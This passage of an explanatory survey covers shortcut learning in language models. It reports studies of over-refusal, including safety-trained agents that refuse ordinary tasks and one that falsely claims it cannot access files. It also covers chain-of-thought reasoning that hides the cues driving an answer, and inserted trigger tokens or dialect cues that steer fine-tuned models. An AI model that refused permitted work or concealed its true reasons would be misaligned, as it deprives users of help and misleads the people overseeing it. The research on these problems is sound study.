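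*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applied this logic to agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose between tools. Its training set combined 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, with 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. The researchers inserted a cue into only one of the two groups and trained a separate agent for each cue, keeping the questions the same. This let them attribute differences in tool choice to the cue. They report that 1,000 examples were enough for the shortcuts to emerge reliably.

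Retraining takes more resources than editing prompts, and the result of a single run may be misleading, because models trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn different rules. The shop should train several assistants on each version of the logs and check whether assistants trained on different versions differ more than those trained on the same version.

### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

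A developer who doesn't yet know which wording to test can search the training data for candidates. *UNMASK*, the pipeline in which a language model proposes surface patterns and writes code to detect them, combines such a search with a causal test. On 5,000 examples from MultiNLI, the language-inference dataset, it produced 625 proposals, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

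Next, the researchers divided the examples into two parts and searched the first for patterns associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. They kept a pattern if the association held up in the second part and the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present as when it was absent. They then grouped patterns that tended to occur together and selected the ten highest-scoring representatives, which included several measures of word overlap and several patterns involving negation.

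None of this involved a trained classifier, so the researchers fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to test whether they relied on the patterns. For each pattern, they looked at examples that contained it but for which the usual label was wrong, like the polite impostors in the refund test. For all ten patterns, both models predicted the usual label more often when the pattern was present. But these examples might have something else in common that misled the models.

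In the last stage, GPT-4o therefore rewrote each example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The researchers used the detection code to confirm the removal and another language model to check the label. They counted a pattern as a cause if the edits lowered the average probability of its usual label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

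Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Each pattern's pass or fail result was the same in all three training runs of each model. Removing word overlap had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the pattern defined overlap. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

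The three patterns that passed only on BERT are good evidence that a correlation in the data doesn't prove a model relies on it. Both models were trained on the same dataset, and all three patterns predicted contradiction in it, but RoBERTa showed no significant dependence on them. A score called feature strength can predict which of several rules a model will learn, but only a test on the trained model can confirm the prediction.

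The paper also emphasizes the one pattern that failed on both models, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest correlation of the ten, with odds of contradiction about ten times as high when it was present. This failure is less convincing because the test had only 27 usable pairs and may have been too small to detect a real effect. The estimated drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that passed on BERT.

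A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments, and judged that 94 kept the correct label. Some of the others softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Such an edit removes the cue but also changes the claim, so a different prediction may be correct. The editing model also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

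Results on other tasks show that the interpretation depends on the edit. On film reviews, *UNMASK* tested 13 groups of sentiment words, and none passed. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rewritten reviews presumably expressed the same opinion in other words. BERT may therefore use words of praise and criticism without depending on any one group of them. In toxicity detection on the online comments, all ten selected patterns passed. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are legitimate evidence of toxicity, so a pattern can pass the causal test without being spurious.

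### Whether a model's stated reasoning reveals the cue

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the assistant wrote "The customer said please, so I'll approve this", the shop could find the problem by reading its reasoning. Several studies have tested how often models disclose a cue that changed their answers.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once without a hint and once with each of six hints toward a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to the main judge, another language model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the hint types, it was lowest, at 35.5%, when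 the hint said that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A second method, which accepted keyword matches and sent the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A model may mention the professor but present its answer as independent reasoning, and a keyword match would count that as disclosure. The wording of the hints may also matter. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%.

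Hints of this kind are also much easier to notice than "please" in a refund request. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared explicit and implicit cues in 15 reasoning models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In every model, the decision to follow a cue appeared less often in the written reasoning when the cue was implicit, and also when it came from a tool's output rather than the user's message. An accidental lexical cue is implicit, so the rates for conspicuous hints are probably too high for the shop's case.

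Arcuschin and colleagues looked for cues of this less obvious kind in seven models from 2025. They reported an attribute only if it changed a model's decisions and the model cited it in its reasoning in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loans when the application used a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 points more when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it rejected one application and called the debt-to-income ratio a serious obstacle. It approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio, so someone reading only one of the explanations would have had no reason to suspect religion.

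The researchers checked their method by instructing a model to apply known biases without mentioning them. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases. Their results show that wording can affect a decision without appearing in the model's explanation, but they don't show which training data produced the biases in the original models.

Reasoning can weaken a cue's effect even when it doesn't disclose the cue. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, having the final Tulu 3 model reason before answering cut how often it adopted the suggested wrong answer from 90% to 1% on arithmetic, but only from 96% to 65% on knowledge questions. The researchers took 109 passages of reasoning that had ended in the suggested answer to a knowledge question and searched them for keywords that might refer to the suggestion. The search flagged two passages, but neither mentioned the suggestion. A keyword search can miss an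 indirect acknowledgement, but the result gives little reason to think the shop could rely on reading the model's reasoning to detect a cue's influence.

The written steps may also have little influence on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined which steps in a model's reasoning affected its conclusion, using 100 questions with and without a cue that suggested an answer. At least one step affected the conclusion in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. The model still wrote reasoning of about the same length when the cue had changed its answer, so an ordinary-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

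Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied how this separation can develop in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with one written step, such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. (The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around after 96.) In one experiment they put random errors into 1% of the problems and 10% of the written steps, but kept the final answers to the original problems. The model first learned to calculate the answer from the written step, which made it right about 90% of the time. With more training it learned to calculate directly from the problem instead, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. It still wrote the step, but its answer no longer depended on it. Ordinary next-token training favoured this switch because the problems contained fewer errors than the written steps.

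Wang and colleagues then added a shortcut. They used problems such as (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, with numbers that wrap around after 37, and treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a cue that the answer was likely to be 0. On problems with this cue, changing the written step affected the model's answer less than it did on the full test set, and the model more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong step. They conclude that shortcuts make stated reasoning less faithful.

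The arithmetic could also explain at least part of this difference. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so a model that followed every step would still give the same answer after someone changed d. Such a model would keep its answer after about 52% of random changes on the shortcut problems and about 8% on the full set. c = 2 is also a poor cue, since the answer is then 0 only about 5% of the time. A better test would use a cue that predicts the answer in training but still leaves the written step necessary to calculate it, as "please" does in the refund logs.

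## Trained models that answer the wording instead of the meaning

The refund assistant is invented, but researchers have found similar behaviour in models that people can download or pay to use. These models may respond to single words, the grammatical form of a sentence, the writer's dialect or the layout of a prompt.

### Sentence form

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* uses software to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, and defines a syntactic template as a sequence of labels that occurs often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions with this template are usually about geography, a model can learn to answer with a country whatever the words around the place name mean. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same template but makes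 no sense.

To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a film's genre. Each kind of fact had its own template, with neutral wording that didn't name the subject area. For countries, one sentence read "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and then tested five versions of each template. The Paris question illustrates them:

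| Version | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Nothing |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | The words, but not the meaning or the template |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | The meaning, but not the template |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Random words replace the originals, but the template stays |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | The template, but not the meaning |

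In-domain tests asked about each kind of fact using the template paired with it in training. Cross-domain tests used a template from another kind of fact, such as the genre template for a question about a country. Each cell below shows the instruction-tuned model's in-domain accuracy, followed by its cross-domain accuracy.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
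| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

On in-domain prompts, all three models did about as well with antonyms as with synonyms, although the antonyms changed the sentence's meaning. Using another domain's template cut accuracy on the exact, synonym and antonym versions by 0.37 to 0.54, and the largest model lost about as much as the smallest. The models rarely answered disfluent prompts correctly, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical. A prompt's form seems to have much effect only when the prompt is close to a normal sentence.

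The neutral wording probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The sentences never named the requested fact, so the template and the subject were the only clues to which fact the researchers wanted. When a film appears in the genre template, a genre is a reasonable answer, even if the answer scored as correct is the film's country of origin. The experiment shows that models can learn to use sentence form, but not how much they use it when the words also state the question.

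The five versions can also help to identify what a model relies on. The paper describes the pattern of results that each kind of reliance should produce:

| What the model relies on | In-domain results | Cross-domain results |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning, as intended | High for exact, synonym and paraphrase, low for the others | The same |
| Words tied to a subject area | High for exact and synonym, low for antonym and disfluent | Low for all |
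| Sentence form tied to a subject area | High for antonym and disfluent as well | Much lower |
| A memorized pair, such as Paris and France | High for all | High for all |
| A memorized prompt | High for exact only | Not needed |

Antonyms and disfluent prompts keep a sentence's form but destroy its meaning, so they can distinguish reliance on words from reliance on sentence form. The cross-domain test identifies memorized pairs, since a model that always connects Paris with France will do so in any template. In the controlled experiment, OLMo-2 behaved as expected of a model that relies on sentence form when given antonyms, but not when given disfluent prompts.

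The researchers then looked for the same habit in models they had not fine-tuned. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data whose creators placed examples into fixed templates. These tasks included Sentiment140, which involves judging the sentiment of tweets, and E-SNLI, a form of language inference. Finding out which template accompanied which example in training is often impractical, so the researchers inferred this from the model's answers. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly when given the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise.

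With synonyms on Sentiment140, accuracy fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on E-SNLI changed little (0.84 to 0.81), which the researchers interpret as memorization. They could confirm only for OLMo-2-7B that the model had trained on these tasks, so they are cautious about the other models.

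Sorting templates this way makes a drop likely. The cross-domain templates are those with which the model has already failed on that example, so it will often fail again when synonyms replace a few words, whatever caused the first failure. General prompt sensitivity could therefore explain much of the gap. The results also fit the profiles poorly. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 in-domain with antonyms and 0.15 with disfluent prompts, which is closer to the profile for words than the one for sentence form. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 0.44 in-domain with synonyms but 0.89 with antonyms, which matches none of the profiles. The controlled experiment is much better evidence for reliance on sentence form.

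Sentence form also affected how often models refused requests.

### Refusals that follow alarming words

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Over-refusal occurs when a model also refuses harmless requests that resemble them. One such harmless request is the earlier question about how to kill a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that this question contains the phrase "how to kill a python".

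*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. It also contains 200 harmful questions made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. Both versions contain the same alarming word, so a model that relies on that word will treat them alike.

Llama 2, then a leading open model, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When the researchers removed the model's original system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

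Röttger and colleagues blame refusals of safe prompts on "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to certain words. Some of the refusals suggest a more complicated cause. When they asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 acknowledged the context but still refused, replying that it could not explain how to harm anyone "whether in a video game or in real life".

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied how safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the deceit is harmful, but safety training pairs the entire request, including "can you help me" and "create a video", with a refusal. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful requests in a training set while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request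 about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time.

They tested these requests on a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, before and after fine-tuning it on refusals and ordinary answers (weighted 0.2 and 0.8 in the loss). Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for the harmless versions from 3.6% to 71%. Across the three rewrites, the rate after fine-tuning fell from 71% to 64% and then 45%. This is good evidence that the harmless parts of a harmful request can become cues for refusal. It is less clear which parts matter, because the last rewrite also dropped details such as the filing cabinet, which changed the topic as well as the wording.

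Refusals can also spread to requests with no alarming words. When Xue and colleagues trained the model on refusals together with a standard set of ordinary instructions, it refused 96% of the problems in a school mathematics test, up from none before.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. But the requests with these words may also have involved more sensitive tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

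The three rates also imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such a word, so most refusals must have had other causes. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keywords and claims of authorization scored only 0.57, while numerical representations of the whole request scored 0.83. Plain word matching is therefore a poor explanation for most of these refusals. They suggest that the models have learned a broader region of requests that resemble harmful ones, and that alarming words can move a request into it.

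Newer models refuse far fewer XSTest questions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of a newer collection, FalseReject. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its questions or on similar ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a similar test of 580 prompts, which includes pairs such as strangling a tangle of Christmas lights and strangling a person.

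Jordan separately counted requests blocked by the providers' safety classifiers. These programs screen requests and can block one regardless of how the model would have answered it. They make commercial models harder to study, because a refusal may not reflect anything the model itself has learned.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave the same 141 biology prompts, some about dangerous organisms, to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, so the paper attributes the difference to how users reach the models rather than to the models' weights. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items, all because of restrictions on cyber content. Its refusal rate on XSTest was under 3%. If a classifier causes such refusals, retraining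 the model won't remove them.

### Agents trained to resist malicious instructions

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by using tools, such as a file browser or a payment system. The text a tool returns may contain malicious instructions, such as a command on a web page to send money to a stranger. Developers therefore train agents to ignore these instructions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested whether this training interferes with ordinary work.

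One study compared two small open models with versions trained using StruQ or SecAlign. StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning and fixed markers that separate instructions from data, while SecAlign uses DPO. The models attempted 97 harmless tasks as agents and, in a separate test, read 61 harmless technical documents containing security terms such as "bypass certificate validation".

| Model | Added training | Valid first step | Tasks completed | Harmless documents refused |
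|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

At the first step, an agent has seen only its instructions and the task, so text returned by a tool can't have caused the failures. The SecAlign models refused almost half of the tasks at this step. One model, asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for doing so. The StruQ models mostly produced tool commands that the software could not read. After such failures, agents often kept retrying until they ran out of steps, although the StruQ version of Llama 3 recovered well enough to complete 80% of its tasks.

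Li and Zhao attribute all of these problems to shortcuts the models learned from surface patterns in the training data. The document test supports this, because the original models refused none of the documents, but the test would be stronger with a matched set of documents that lacked the security terms. The first-step failures are weaker evidence of such shortcuts, because a request for a quarterly report contains no alarming words, and unreadable commands may mean that the model has partly lost the ability to use tools.

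One of the trained models, Meta SecAlign, was almost unharmed, although the abstract claims that this kind of training "systematically destroys agent competence". The model, which builds on Llama 3.1 8B, took a valid first step in 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%, about as many as the original Llama 3. It refused 0.2% of harmless texts, a figure that must come from a set larger than the 61 documents, since one refusal among those would be 1.6%. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial agents.

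### Dialect and formatting

A user's dialect should rarely affect whether a model's advice is safe. A preliminary experiment tested whether it does for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The experimenter wrote requests in Standard American English, and GPT-5.1 rewrote them in African American Vernacular English. For example, "how do I make a quick buck?" became "how I make a quick buck?" The model answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o scored the answers for how well they matched human values. The average scores for the two dialects were nearly identical.

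The result changed for a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The questions in its training data were in Standard American English, and it gave less harmful answers to most test requests when they were written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The experimenter then trained a new version on about 7,000 examples, half pairing AAVE requests with harmful answers and half pairing Standard American English requests with good answers. This version gave clearly worse answers to AAVE requests, so a model can learn dialect as a cue for bad behaviour if the training data connect the two.

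This experiment used one family of models and only a few test requests, some of which went against the general pattern. A test this small can't rule out differences of the size that Arcuschin and colleagues detected with thousands of application pairs. Machine-written dialect may also differ from how people write. The last model shows what deliberate training can do, but doesn't imply that ordinary training data create the same association.

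Formatting usually carries even less meaning than dialect. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported the accuracy gaps of up to 76 points mentioned earlier. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the largest gap occurred in LLaMA-2-13B, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Sensitivity to format persisted in larger models, with more examples and after instruction tuning. Rewording the instructions can have similar effects. Sadrieh cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' rankings.

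*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested formatting again with four instruction-tuned models, seven tasks and 140,000 responses. Sensitivity varied sharply across models. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring software could extract an answer from the response, which supports Hua and colleagues' argument that scoring methods exaggerate sensitivity. When the software can't extract an answer, a reader might still find the right one in the response, but a program that depends on a fixed format would fail.

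Some evidence suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts in plain text and three structured formats. Format still affected GPT-4, the more capable model, but less than it affected GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and two are not enough to establish a trend. The low refusal rates on XSTest are more recent, but they concern alarming words, not layout.

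Weidener and colleagues found that the wording of a system prompt can still have a large effect on refusals. They tested five models on 36 of their biology prompts with four alternative system prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Some of this variation could be appropriate, because different system prompts can describe different situations.

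### When wording is evidence about the speaker

People also draw conclusions from wording, so some of the effects above may be reasonable inferences. Someone who heard "Where is Paris undefined?" would probably assume a slip of the tongue and answer "France". A model that does the same has arguably understood the speaker well. This interpretation fits the antonym results in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, but not the loss of accuracy when a prompt uses another domain's template.

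The same reasoning might explain an odd result from Campbell and colleagues. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission or belonged to the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%. They point out that attackers often claim to have permission, so a model may have learned to distrust the claim.

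How much a model should distrust a claim of permission depends on how common attackers are and how much more often they make the claim than defenders do. If 1 in 100 people who ask about malware is an attacker, and attackers claim permission three times as often as defenders, the odds that someone who makes the claim is an attacker are 3 to 99. The claim therefore raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, which could justify a refusal only if the model was already close to refusing the request for good reason.

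An inference about the speaker should also have a similar effect in different languages. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "I am a defense lawyer" to harmless requests about crime and other sensitive subjects. The statements made three of four small open models refuse at least twice as often, while Qwen 3's refusal rate hardly changed.

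The researchers also asked the models to extract information from court judgments, with and without a statement that the user worked for a national supreme court. In English, the statement raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. In German, the rate for the same passages rose only from 25.6% to 28.5%. The user's job is equally relevant in both languages, so an inference about the user can't easily explain the difference. In English, two of the models refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after an instruction to ignore content restrictions, although such an instruction is much better evidence of bad intent.

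Other changes in wording, such as the order of two options, reveal nothing about the speaker. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In a task about autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The researchers suspect that the wording triggered the refusals, but they could not confirm this because the safety filter returned no reason. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the choices.

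## Which cue fine-tuning learns when several fit the data

In the refund logs, "please" and a legitimate request always appear together, so an assistant can get every training decision right by using either one. The logs therefore don't determine how it will treat a polite but illegitimate request after training. To learn which feature a model is likely to rely on, researchers build datasets in which several features predict the label, then test the trained model on examples where those features predict different labels.

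### How an easy cue gets ahead

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The more a weight affects the loss, the faster it changes. A very small classifier can show what happens when two features compete.

Suppose the classifier receives two numbers for each request. The first is +3 if the request contains "please" and −3 if it doesn't. The second is +1 if the request is legitimate and −1 if it isn't. (These sizes are invented. The word gets the larger number because a model can detect it more easily.) The classifier multiplies the numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In the logs the two numbers always have the same sign, so the total favours the right decision by the same amount every time:

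m = 3w₁ + w₂

The probability of the right decision is σ(m), and the loss is −log σ(m). Each training step changes the weights as follows, where η is a small fixed number:

change in w₁ = η × 3 × (1 − σ(m))

change in w₂ = η × 1 × (1 − σ(m))

If both weights start at zero, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂, and "please" contributes 90% of m. When m reaches 4.6, the classifier gives the right decision a probability of 99%. By then the factor 1 − σ(m) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so both weights have almost stopped changing. For a polite impostor, the two contributions have opposite signs and the total is 0.8 × 4.6, or about 3.7, in favour of a refund, so the classifier grants the refund with a probability of about 98%.

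This classifier could learn the policy. Without "please" in the data, it would reach the same loss using legitimacy alone, but in about ten times as many steps. Real networks also change how they represent features as they learn, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide to them.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a similar process in language models. Once a model recognizes a familiar phrase, its predictions improve and the loss drops, even if it hasn't learned the features that require reasoning. The paper therefore treats an early drop in an example's loss as a sign that the example contains an easy feature.

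Researchers call the tendency to learn simpler rules simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains it by comparing learning with file compression. The favoured rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that record the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the "please" rule takes 10 bits to describe and the refund policy, which predicts every decision, takes 500. If "please" predicts the decision in 99% of the logs, recording the exceptions takes about 0.08 bits per log, so the policy needs fewer bits in total after about 6,000 logs. If "please" also predicts every decision, the policy needs more bits however many logs there are.

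More data can therefore move a model from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature, but only if the data contains exceptions to the shortcut. The theory also predicts cases where more data does harm, because it makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

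*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2020 in which neither larger models nor standard regularization was enough to solve the problem. In the paper's own experiment, researchers trained a network, identified the main directions in its weights and blocked those directions in the next round of training. The network then learned features it had previously missed, so those features had been learnable all along.

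### One date in a film review

Many developers can't afford to adjust all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 1, training adjusts 8,192 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million, and at rank 64 it adjusts about 524,000. A low rank also restricts the correction to a few independent directions.

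Sekhsaria and colleagues used LoRA to test how easily inserted tokens could control a classifier's predictions. In their simplest experiment, they added one date at a random position in every training review of one class and trained at rank 64. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews.

| Training data | Test reviews assigned to class 0 | Test reviews assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
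| A date in every class 0 review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every class 1 review | 512 | 24,488 |

The date moved 98% to 99% of predictions to its class, regardless of the review's content. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis by one of the same researchers, adds that different reviews received different dates. The model had therefore learned to respond to dates in general, not just to one string.

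This training set resembles the refund logs, because the date gave the right label every time. Most of the other experiments used a weaker correlation, with tokens in only half of the reviews of one class. "Light" injection meant one token per review, and "heavy" injection meant tokens equal to 10% of the review's length. The researchers tested each model with and without the tokens, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the tokens added. These are the results for a model with 335 million parameters:

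| Injection | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, country names | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Light, web markup | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Light, dates | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Heavy, country names | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Heavy, web markup | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Heavy, dates | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

These numbers understate the effect of the tokens. Only a quarter of the test reviews contained tokens, so the largest possible gain was 25 points. A gain of 11.54 points means that the tokens corrected the model's answer on about 46% of the reviews that contained them.

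Sekhsaria and colleagues conclude that a higher rank increases reliance on the tokens under light injection and reduces it under heavy injection. The table supports this except for dates under light injection, where the gain fell slightly as rank rose. At rank 64, all six gains lie between 2.8 and 4.3 points, so the opposite trends come mostly from differences among the rank 1 models.

To explain this, Mateos Salles proposes that an inserted token changes the model's internal state in roughly one direction, so even a rank 1 correction can capture it, while sentiment requires several. Under light injection, he argues, the token is enough to lower the loss, so extra rank only sharpens the model's response to it. Under heavy injection, the token no longer accounts for all of the data, and the model uses the extra rank for sentiment.

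The second half of this explanation is doubtful, because in both settings half of the reviews in the class contained none of the tokens. The tokens therefore left the same number of labels unexplained. The settings differed in how strong the signal was within each review.

Training time accounts for part of the heavy-injection result, since longer training reduced the models' reliance on the tokens without eliminating it. In the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, tokens added 20.1 points at rank 1 after 500 training steps but 5.3 after 30,000. At rank 64 the gain fell from 7.0 to 4.3. The rank 1 model seems to have learned the tokens quickly and the sentiment later, as one would expect if models learn the easiest cue first.

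The rank effect also varies between datasets. Mateos Salles repeated the heavy-injection tests with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, using two small models and four datasets. He reports that the gain from the tokens generally shrank as rank rose, but it was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in only four of the eight cases. A developer therefore can't count on a particular rank to protect a model.

Results for larger models are mixed. On film reviews with heavy injection, the tokens added less than 1 point of accuracy for Llama 3 8B but 12.3 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The small gain for Llama doesn't prove that it didn't learn to use the tokens. If a model already classifies 96% of the reviews correctly, and a quarter of the reviews contain the tokens, they can correct at most 4% of that quarter, which raises overall accuracy by 1 point. Putting the tokens into reviews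 of the wrong class would be a better test.

### Warning signs and cleaning

Sekhsaria and colleagues propose detecting this problem from a model's attention, the weight it gives each token when building its representation of a text. They calculate the entropy of the attention in the same way as for labels. The entropy is high when the model spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens.

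In one example from the smallest model, attention entropy was 6.90 bits for a review with inserted dates and 7.60 bits for a review without them, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 119 and 194 tokens respectively. In every case the paper examined, entropy for the class with inserted tokens was less than 95% of the entropy for the other class, and the paper suggests this threshold as a warning sign.

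The threshold needs more testing, because the researchers already knew which class contained the tokens and don't report how often ordinary datasets cross it. Shorter texts also tend to have lower entropy, so a dataset with short complaints and long praise could trigger the warning without any inserted token.

Automatic rewriting did not reliably remove the tokens either. Mateos Salles had language models paraphrase reviews with inserted tokens, and the models sometimes treated the tokens as part of the review's content. When "Argentina" followed a review of an unnamed biographical film, one model produced a review of a film about Argentina. He then selected eight cases in which at least 75% of the inserted tokens had survived and fine-tuned a classifier on the paraphrased reviews. Adding the opposite class's token to test reviews changed between 62% and 85% of the classifier's predictions.

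### Supervised and preference tuning compared

The cue a model learns may also depend on the training objective. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from responses marked as good or bad). It used instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

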